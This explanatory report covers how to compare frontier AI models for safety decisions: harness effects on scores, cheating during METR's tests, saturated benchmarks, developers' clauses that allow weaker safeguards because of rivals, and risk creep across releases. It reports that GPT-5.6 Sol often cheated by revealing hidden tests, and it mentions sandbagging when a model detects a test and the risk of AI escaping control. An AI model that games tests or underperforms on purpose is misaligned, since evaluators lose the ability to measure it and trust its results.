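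When the results point in different directions, testers can decline to rank the models. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for comparing a new AI system with the one it replaces, in which one system dominates another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither dominates, the two are incomparable, and testers should say what further evidence would settle the comparison. For example, a model that is worse than its reference at nine dangerous tasks but better at the tenth would be incomparable with it, and there would be good reason to assess the new model fully on the tenth task.

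### The same treatment for both models

Statistics can only account for chance. If testers treat the two models differently, a larger sample just gives a more precise wrong answer.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, show how much the harness can change a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Anyone who compared the two scores as if they came from different models would see a 37-point gain, even though the model was the same.

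According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many press reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The like-for-like gap was about 55 points instead of 92, which is still large. The opposite mismatch would be worse for safety. If a company ran its new model in a plain harness and its old one in the best available, the comparison could miss a real gain.

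Treating two models equally can mean using different settings for each, because a prompt that suits the old model may suit the new one badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but lets prompts and settings vary if the aim is to see what each model can do at its best. The network is a group of governments that includes the UK, the US and the EU. Consistent scoring matters because the scoring method can change the result considerably. Singh raised one model's result on a mathematics test from 23% to 57% just by changing how the software picked the final answer out of the text.

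To find out whether a new model is more dangerous, testers want to see each model at its best, so they need to put equal effort into each. Outsiders can't easily check effort, but they can check that both models were tested with identical settings. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled. A developer seeking an exemption could do the same and claim it only if the new model is no more capable than the reference in both comparisons.

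The guide also warns that tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes testers make. Its rule of thumb is to keep 20 to 30% of the questions for that score. For a 500-question benchmark, that is only 100 to 150 questions, far fewer than the 690 in the example. To keep 690 for the final score, a company would need at least 2,300 questions in total, or a much smaller tuning set than the guide suggests.

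Developers need to take the same care with computing time. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In figures reported by The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, about 8% of the cyber tasks required a budget of more than 10 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

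AISI found that progress at the frontier looks faster when measured at higher budgets, so a comparison at a small budget can miss much of a new model's lead even if both models get the same amount. Testers should run both models at several budgets. If the gap is still widening at the largest one, they haven't found its full size.

### Retesting the old model

Comparing the new model's result with an old score from weaker elicitation overstates the gain. This is cautious when the developer is seeking an exemption, so the case for exempting a model that passes anyway is strong. Usually the new model will fail, though, and the developer will want to retest the old model with current methods.

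Retesting the reference can undermine the earlier judgement that it was safe. Suppose the reference scored 40% in 2025, and the company judged its risks acceptable on that basis. In 2026, with better tools, it scores 60%, the same as the new model. The two are equally capable, but the company has to reassess the reference's risks at the higher score before it can use the comparison to argue that the new model's risks are acceptable.

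Testers also need some evidence that their method works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where the method should find no difference, and then runs cases with a known effect. A developer could also include a model that everyone agrees is stronger than the reference. If the test can't distinguish that model from the reference, it can't show that the new model is equal to the reference.

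### When a model cheats

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
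| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Even if everyone agreed on the scoring, that estimate wouldn't support a company's claim that Sol was no more capable than models already in use, because its interval extends to 40 hours, more than three times the estimate.

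Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a test of software engineering, since the model didn't do the work. It makes less sense when the worry is cyberattacks, because finding a hidden test suite and extracting its contents takes some of the same skills as breaking into a computer. If the new model does this more often than the reference, marking every attempt as a failure lowers its score for using a dangerous skill. Testers could report two scores for each model, one counting cheating as failure and one counting it as success, and treat a large rise in cheating as a difference that needs its own explanation.

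METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but an outside comparison can quickly come to depend on the developer's own figures.

A model might also perform below its ability when it detects a test. If the new model does so more often than the old one, the measured gain will be too small, and confidence bounds will not reveal the error.

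### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer separate them. Saturation can make two models look similar even when they aren't. If two models each score about 99% on 500 questions and disagree on 1% of them, the upper bound on the gain is about 0.7 points, which would pass almost any margin. One of the models might still be far better at harder tasks outside the benchmark. A benchmark that neither model can do at all has the same problem.

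Astra's results show that a benchmark can hide differences when scores are near the maximum. Across the six reasoning settings that ARC Prize tried, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, but between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter scores would think that the setting hardly mattered. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, listed OpenAI's own figures for two hacking benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for Sol. If Astra's successor is better at hacking, only ExploitGym could show the gain, because no model can score above 100% on ExploitBench.

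Longer tasks help distinguish models only until the models master those too. AISI reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which would take a person up to 12 hours. As a result, the upper ends of its estimates for the two models became very wide, which at least makes the uncertainty visible. If a developer reported the same results as a plain success rate, both models would score near 100% and appear equivalent.

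Before relying on a benchmark, a developer should therefore check that the reference model scores well below the maximum. The International Network's guide advises evaluators of frontier models to check for saturation when choosing tests. If every available test of a dangerous skill is saturated, the developer has no evidence that the two models are similar in that skill and should assess the new model in full.

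## Does a rival's model justify weaker safeguards?

A company might show that its new model is no more capable than a rival's model, which answers dangerous questions that the company's own model refuses. The company could then argue that its strict filters achieve little, because anyone they stop can use the rival's model instead. Several leading developers have included some version of this argument in their safety frameworks. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warned that the approach could raise total risk and that nobody should accept it as best practice without much more analysis.

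### From open weights to rivals' safeguards

Nuclear engineers and transport regulators used the concept of marginal risk before AI developers did. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues as one of the works that brought it into AI. That paper is about open foundation models, which include general-purpose models with downloadable weights.

The idea suits that debate because nobody can recall published weights, so the developer gets only one chance to decide. Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can study its internal workings, and defenders can adapt it to look for flaws in their own software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises comparing a release with existing tools and with closed models, whose developers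 keep the weights to themselves, to isolate what it adds. If the release only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, its added risk is minimal.

For this comparison, testers have to measure the most dangerous version of the released model that someone could make. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Testers therefore attack the model, for instance by fine-tuning it for biological or cyber misuse, and compare the result with other open and closed models. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have recently done this, but that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

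A closed model can be a misleading baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tampered version of the new open model solves 55% of a set of laboratory problems and a tampered version of the best existing open model solves 52%. The leading closed model solves 70% with its safeguards off, but outsiders who try to get around its filters reach only 15%. Compared with the 70% score, the new model adds nothing, but only the closed model's developer can use it with the safeguards off. A malicious user's best option was 52% and is now 55%, so the release adds 3 points. If no earlier open model existed, the best option would have been the closed model at 15%, and the release would add 40 points.

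Developers later applied the same reasoning to safeguards on models they host themselves, but the argument is weaker there. Published weights stay available, but a rival that hosts its own model might repair its filters next week or withdraw the model. A company that had lowered its own safeguards in response to the rival's model could then become the easiest source of dangerous help.

### What the clauses allowed

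Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so through the baselines already described, which they use to judge how dangerous a model is. The other three did so in clauses that let them change their safeguards.

| Developer and date | What has to have happened | What the developer must do |
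|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Consult government authorities before loosening its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer has passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest in making the case for US regulation |
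| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it, stay more protective than the rival and share supporting information |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | The clause sets no further condition |

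Between 2023 and 2024, Anthropic changed a clause that let it lower its safeguards in an emergency so that it also covered ordinary competition. The later version would have let Anthropic lower them based on a forecast, before a rival had released anything, and didn't require it to stay safer than the rival.

OpenAI's clause had stricter conditions, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises, but it still drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. The promise to stay "more protective" than the rival allows large cuts in safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could go down to 30% and keep that promise. The promise does prevent two companies that both follow it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the less protective of the two can never invoke the clause against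 the other. But the least careful company in the industry, which may have made no such promise, still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. That leaves the condition about overall risk as the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction during 2025. In February it wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt ...". It removed that line in September, but kept the view that some protections do little for society unless the whole field adopts them.

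None of these clauses, as written, required a company to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

### Anthropic's new starting point

Anthropic dropped its clause about rivals in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause, which was in a footnote, had made the commitment conditional all along.

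The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, including keeping at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including having security good enough to stop theft by most state-backed attackers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

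Anthropic listed three commitments that depend on competitors. It will delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything. The first two commitments are hard to trigger. In a close race, Anthropic will seldom have the clear evidence the first requires that nobody else is about to catch up, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make the argument. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

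Anthropic can still use a rival's model to justify going ahead, but has to explain itself. If it finds that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, and it defends its decision partly on marginal risk, its Risk Report must cover four topics:

- how its capabilities and protections compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
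- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

This is better than the old clause because people other than the executives have to agree and the public can read the reasoning. Its weakness is that the company decides whether the role was major. Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, left the approval rule unchanged. Between the two versions, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to ask for an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, so the Trust no longer has to rely only on the company's account. In April Anthropic also clarified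 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework, which contains its clause, the foundation of its approach. It has been rewriting the framework since August, and nobody outside the company knows whether the new version will keep the clause. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which at least shows that it doesn't always release a model because rivals are releasing theirs.

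### The developers' case

The developers argue that a safeguard is worth having only if it prevents harm. If a terrorist can get the same help from another model, a filter that turns him away prevents no harm. The filter will also sometimes refuse legitimate questions from vaccine researchers or security engineers, and the staff who maintain it could instead be working on a danger that the company can reduce. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back safeguards in this situation seems reasonable at first sight.

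The argument for weaker safeguards is strongest when the protection is expensive and an equally capable model is free to download. Google DeepMind's security clause and the EU Code's security exemption both cover roughly this case.

In 2026, Anthropic argued more broadly that if one developer pauses to build better protections while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if that developer had kept going. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would take its place, and any company might say that about itself.

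Another argument is about honesty. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause when it mattered, or drop the promise and say why. They prefer the third. The second would have rewarded the company for arguing that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, but without also publishing more, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will attract much less attention than a pause would have.

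Developers seldom mention commercial pressure in their frameworks, but weaker safeguards are cheaper. Strong safeguards can also pay for themselves. According to Williams and colleagues, a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company ahead of future regulation may have more say in how governments write it.

### What a developer has to establish

Even if the argument is sound, a company has to get three facts right before acting on it.

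First, it must show that the rival's model has really passed the capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections without having determined whether the model needed them, and said that such assessments take longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic's staff had the weights and could run any test, whereas a competitor would have only the public product and published scores. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models.

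The second fact, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, is hard for outsiders to verify. They can see a refusal, but they can't see a team that monitors conversations and closes suspicious accounts the next day, and companies keep some protections secret so that attackers can't work around them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to compare them reliably with a rival's.

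Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. To do this, it must decide how large an increase is meaningful and which protections it can cut without exceeding that amount. OpenAI uses the word "meaningful" for the increase and Anthropic's old clause used "small", but neither term comes with a figure.

Staff may also overrate their own safeguards and so think there is room to weaken them. The frameworks don't explain how the companies would carry out any of the three steps. OpenAI has promised to share information that supports its claim, which would at least let others look for mistakes.

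### When total risk still rises

Williams and colleagues show that the company could add to the danger by lowering its own safeguards even if it has judged its rival correctly, meaning that the two models are equally capable and the rival's has no effective safeguards.

For misuse, the company's argument works only if malicious users know about the rival's model and are willing to switch to it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to use AI for a serious cyberattack. Each has a 1% chance of success with an unguarded model and a 0.1% chance with a guarded one. Some would go to the rival, and the rest would use the company's better-known model.

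| People who would use the rival's model | Expected attacks if the company keeps its safeguards | Expected attacks if it lowers them | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.7 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 950 | 9.55 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The company's safeguards are useless only in the last row. In the first row, they prevent nearly two thirds of the attacks, even though the same capability is freely available elsewhere. A company that wants to rely on the argument should therefore estimate how many people would switch, but none of the clauses calls for this. A public announcement of the kind OpenAI promised might also change that number, because attackers could learn from it that an unguarded model exists.

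A malicious user might also combine the two models. One might be better at planning an experiment and the other at writing software to run the equipment, so together they could help more than either would alone. Williams and colleagues think a second unguarded model would probably give attackers some extra benefit.

Accident risks grow with the number of users, so every additional user of a poorly protected model adds risk, whatever other companies' chatbots do.

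The argument is weakest for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Here, no malicious user is choosing between models, so each system adds its own risk. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Several escaped systems might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

Lowering safeguards can also hurt the company. A court may ask whether the company could have foreseen a harm, which is hard to deny if it once protected against that harm. Public trust may suffer too, particularly if an incident follows.

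### The moral objection and a calculation

Some critics reject this reasoning because "others are doing it" is normally a poor excuse for endangering people. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find similar reasoning in biology, where another laboratory working with a virus that others already handle may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its director can't excuse this by pointing to an equally careless laboratory nearby.

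The critics also point out that only a handful of companies develop frontier models. If these companies contribute equally to a risk and their contributions add up, each one's share is somewhere between a third and a tenth. Even a tenth of a serious chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

This simple division can exaggerate what one company adds, because a catastrophe only has to happen once. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe enough to prevent a disaster and to stop later, more dangerous systems. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ). The last column repeats the calculation with each developer's chance of building such a system at 1% instead of 80%.

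| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe if each has an 80% chance | Chance of catastrophe if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.00% | 0.90% |
| 2 | 86.40% | 1.79% |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.67% |

In the 80% case the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. In the 1% case it adds 0.88 points, a third of the total, as the simple division predicts. The simple division therefore works well for small risks but not for large ones. The figures are arbitrary, but they show why a low marginal risk is not reassuring by itself. The third developer in the 80% case can correctly report that its contribution is small, but it is small because the first two have already made a catastrophe very likely.

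The real contribution could be smaller than this because developers use similar techniques. If those techniques are unsafe, all of their systems may fail for the same reason, and one more developer changes little. The contribution could also be larger, because an extra competitor may push everyone to hurry and take more risks. The calculation leaves out this effect because it keeps each developer's chances constant.

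Each of the three developers can make the same calculation and truthfully say that the world would be only 2.88 points safer without it, but if all three stopped, the world would be 89.28 points safer. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems add less risk when one considers the risks "unavoidably" posed by others. "Unavoidably" is accurate for weights that are already on the internet, but less accurate for a competitor's next model, which that competitor could still decide not to build.

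How to change the outcome depends on what the developers want. If each is willing to stop once the others do, they mainly need a way to check on one another, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards would suit that case. If each would rather continue while the others stop, promises won't hold without someone to enforce them. Anthropic concluded that its recommendations would probably work best with third parties overseeing all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund reply that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should push harder for regulation.

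### Scaling scrutiny to the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues use the comparison to decide how closely to examine a new model, which is safer than using it to decide which protections to remove. They wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework was published in November 2026 and applies to open-weight models close to the frontier.

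Their advice depends on how a release compares with the best closed models. If it is more capable, they recommend the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. If it is about equal, they consider standardised tests and shared safety guidance enough. If it is well below them, they recommend only a simplified evaluation, with the rest left to the community and the industry.

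This puts the most effort where the least is known, but the closed frontier is a questionable standard for judging danger. Like the baseline in the AI Act, it rises as models improve, so the same model could need an outside audit one year and only a simplified evaluation the next. Closed models also have filters, so an open model that merely matches one could be the first to give those abilities to people the filters would have stopped.

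Tse and colleagues reduce both problems by also using thresholds that don't depend on the frontier. They recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. An open-weight model should also have a lower capability threshold than a closed one, because its developer can't filter requests or close accounts. Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 60% for closed models and 45% for open ones. If an open model scores 50% when the best closed model scores 80%, the first rule would allow its release after a light evaluation because it is far behind, but the model has crossed the threshold for open models. A developer should follow the stricter result.

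How low the threshold should be depends on who could misuse the model and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Few people can afford to retrain a very large model, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users who could not have done the work themselves. Better screening of DNA orders or stronger cyber defences would let society tolerate more capable models, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable a few years later.

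A comparison at the time of release soon goes out of date. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. If users can bypass such a model's refusals, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training can weaken the refusals again. They therefore ask developers to retest the affected parts whenever there is a material change in any of the following:

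- training data
- post-training methods
- architecture
- the model's ability to use tools or act as an agent
- the form of release

Like OpenAI's framework, this rule can require new tests when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already hosts, even though the model is no more capable. The developer still has to decide what counts as "material". Retesting also does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded and altered, so it is most useful before publication.

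Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how a developer can use that time. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only when it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so it has an interest in presenting the release as a good example, but the order of the steps makes sense because the company could still have restricted or withdrawn the model until it published the weights. Publication made GLM-5.3 part of the baseline that every other developer can cite.

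## Can many small steps add up to a large one without setting off a trigger?

Once a model is on the market, its developer will usually compare its next model with that one, and other developers can include it in their baselines. If each accepted model becomes the reference for the next, a rule that limits the size of each step doesn't limit the total. Suppose a company must run a full assessment whenever a new model scores at least 5 points more than its predecessor. If each new model improves by 4 points, scores rise by 40 points over ten releases without triggering an assessment.

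The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this build-up "risk creep". It warns that many small increases in risk may compound into a significant one even though no single model crosses a threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies have little reason to exaggerate the problem, because in 2025 all of their frameworks allowed some comparison with what was already available.

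### Eight small steps by one developer

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A 5-point gain would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a full assessment, although no developer is known to use it.

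The table shows how that trigger would have worked on OpenAI's models, using scores that Epoch AI published in July 2026. It lists GPT-5 and each later model, up to GPT-5.5 Pro, that outscored all of the company's earlier ones.

| Model | Release | Score | Gain over OpenAI's previous best | Gain over GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
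| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 0.97 | 4.72 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 | 5.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.22 | 0.37 | 6.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 1.69 | 7.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.63 | 0.72 | 8.63 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | 2.66 | 11.29 |

The largest step is 3.27 points, so the trigger never fires, although the last model is 11.29 points ahead of the first. If the link with METR's time horizon still held, that gain would correspond to tasks nearly five times as long. Several of these models came out on the same day, which makes the steps look smaller. Counting only the best model from each date raises the largest step to 4.24 points, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, which is still below the 5-point threshold.

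The same trigger fires at GPT-5.3 Codex if the gain is measured from GPT-5 instead. If OpenAI had then fully assessed that model and made it the new reference, the trigger would have fired again at GPT-5.5 Pro, which is 5.44 points higher. The rule would have required two full assessments in under nine months instead of none. OpenAI had other reasons to test these models, so the example is about the rule and not how carefully the company behaved.

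Statistical uncertainty makes the small steps even easier to overlook. Epoch's confidence intervals for neighbouring models in the table overlap heavily, so a company could describe nearly every step as too small to be sure of. But the intervals for GPT-5 (147.3 to 156.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro (158.4 to 170.3) don't overlap.

The exact point at which the trigger fires is less certain than the total gain. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores shift a little. In a later edition, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.07, which would set off the trigger one model earlier, by a margin of 0.07 points. The total gain up to GPT-5.5 Pro is 11.71 points in that edition, and no single step exceeds 3.04.

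The choice of predecessor matters too. The table leaves out GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, because it scored slightly below GPT-5. If the rule compared each model with the one released before it, whether or not that model had set a record, GPT-5.2 Pro's gain over GPT-5.1 would be 4.88 points in the first edition and 5.44 in the later one, and only the later edition would set off the trigger. A developer using an index like this one should therefore choose the edition in advance, or treat any result close to the threshold as a trigger.

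### Releasing more often

Critics of marginal risk argue that a developer can make each step as small as it likes by releasing more often, without slowing its progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the 5 points needed to set off the trigger take about 130 days. A developer that keeps up with the frontier and releases a new best model every three months gains about 3.5 points each time and never sets off the trigger. If it releases one every six months, it gains about 7 points and sets off the trigger every time, though its total gain over a year is the same.

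OpenAI never went longer than 65 days between the release dates in the table, but Google did. By Epoch's July figures, Gemini 3 Pro was 7.26 points ahead of Google's previous best, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from five months earlier, so it would have set off the trigger.

There is no sign that OpenAI timed its releases to keep the steps small, and competition for customers is reason enough to release often. Frequent releases can also help safety, because users and defenders have time to adapt to each change and problems may be found while they are still minor. It would be a mistake to discourage frequent releases, but a rule should require the same amount of testing for the same total gain in capability, however many releases a developer divides it into.

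One way to do that would be to limit the gain per year instead of per release. A developer could then release as often as it liked, but would have to stop for a full assessment once its models had gained 5 points within twelve months. Splitting a gain into several smaller releases within a year would no longer avoid an assessment, although a company that gained 4 points every year could still avoid one indefinitely.

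### Several developers at once

Risk can also build up if several developers each take a step that is acceptable by itself. In the earlier invented example, existing AI models together added 200 expected deaths a year, and a new one added 10. If five developers each release four such models in a year, and the increases simply add up, the new models together add 200 expected deaths a year. That equals the total from all the earlier models, yet each developer can truthfully report that each of its releases added 10.

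Adding up the increases is more accurate for accidents than for misuse, because a second model that helps attackers in the same way as the first may give them little extra help.

Using rivals' models as the baseline can also hide a large step by one company. Gemini 3 Pro was 7.26 points ahead of Google's previous best model but only 2.95 points ahead of GPT-5 Pro, the best model available. A comparison with GPT-5 Pro alone would not have shown the larger gain, which is the relevant one for judging whether Google's last safety assessment still applied.

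If every developer had used the best model on the market as its reference, none would have taken a 5-point step between August 2025 and June 2026. In Epoch's later edition, eight models from three companies held the record during that period, from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best score rose by 12.48 points in total, but the largest single step was 3.16.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar effect when companies weaken their safeguards. In what they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, each company reasonably judges that its own change adds little risk, and nobody notices the total risk. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, one careless company causes the others to drop their protections quickly. The gradual dynamic may provoke less public anger at first, and so less pressure to stop it. Williams and colleagues think it is plausible, especially if no regulator or other body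 monitors the total.

A careful company can't keep small steps from adding up across the industry on its own. The Frontier Model Forum notes that irresponsible developers might release risky models without considering the effect on everyone else, and so raise the baseline for the whole industry. Even if a careful company then takes only tiny steps from that baseline, it starts from a higher level of risk.

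### Medical devices, drugs and railways

Other fields have relied on comparison with an earlier product for decades, and each has handled drift differently.

Under a route Congress created in 1976, a company can sell most medical devices of moderate risk in the United States after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The older device, called the predicate, may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to products sold before 1976. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of a recalled metal hip implant through 95 devices and more than five decades.

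Under American law, the riskiest devices generally need full approval based on their own evidence, and a company can't use a predicate that the FDA or a court has forced off the market. These rules limit the problem, but they don't stop small changes from adding up across a chain of ordinary devices. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the whole process, but the FDA kept it. In 2018 the agency reported that nearly a fifth of devices cleared this way relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it proposed steering companies towards newer ones.

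That advice would be harmful if regulators copied it for AI triggers. A newer medical device is often a better reference because it meets more recent safety standards, but a newer AI model is usually more capable, so using it as the reference makes the next model's gain look smaller. The EU Code's clause on models sold before July 2025, like the American treatment of pre-1976 devices, accepts an old product as a starting point without requiring a full assessment of it.

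Drug researchers face this problem, which statisticians call biocreep, when a new drug only has to be nearly as good as an existing one. Suppose 40% of patients recover on a placebo and 70% on the established drug, and a new drug's recovery rate can be up to 10 points below that of its reference drug. If each new drug is 9 points worse than the last and becomes the reference for the next, the recovery rate falls to 61%, 52%, 43% and then 34%, so the fourth new drug is worse than the placebo.

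The FDA's guidance on such trials addresses this problem by tying the margin to the established drug's advantage over a placebo, as measured in earlier trials. The new drug has to keep a meaningful part of that advantage, so the comparison still refers to a fixed point outside the chain. A drug that researchers have only compared with another drug is a weaker reference, because nobody has directly measured its advantage over a placebo.

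Biocreep may also be less common than the example suggests. In 2010, Everson-Stewart and Emerson published simulations of successive trials and found that it was rare unless the reference drug's effect changed between trials. One reason is that a drug that is truly 9 points worse will seldom pass a test with a 10-point margin unless the trial is very large. Another is that drug developers try to make better drugs, so a series of slightly worse ones would be bad luck. AI developers also try to improve their models, but those improvements are the drift that safety staff worry about, so small gains will naturally add up in the same direction.

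GAMAB, the European rail rule that Williams and colleagues cite, is stricter. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one, so the risk of each new system can't rise over a chain of comparisons, apart from errors in measuring it. The rule applies to one system at a time, though, so adding more equally safe systems can still raise the total number of accidents.

The EU Code's test for a similarly safe model resembles the rail rule but allows a small tolerance. Neither test would suit a company's most capable models, because almost every new one is more capable than the last. Such a model could meet the rail rule only if the developer improved its safeguards fast enough to keep the risk from rising, and nobody can yet measure that risk well enough to check whether it has risen.

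### Four ways to stop the drift

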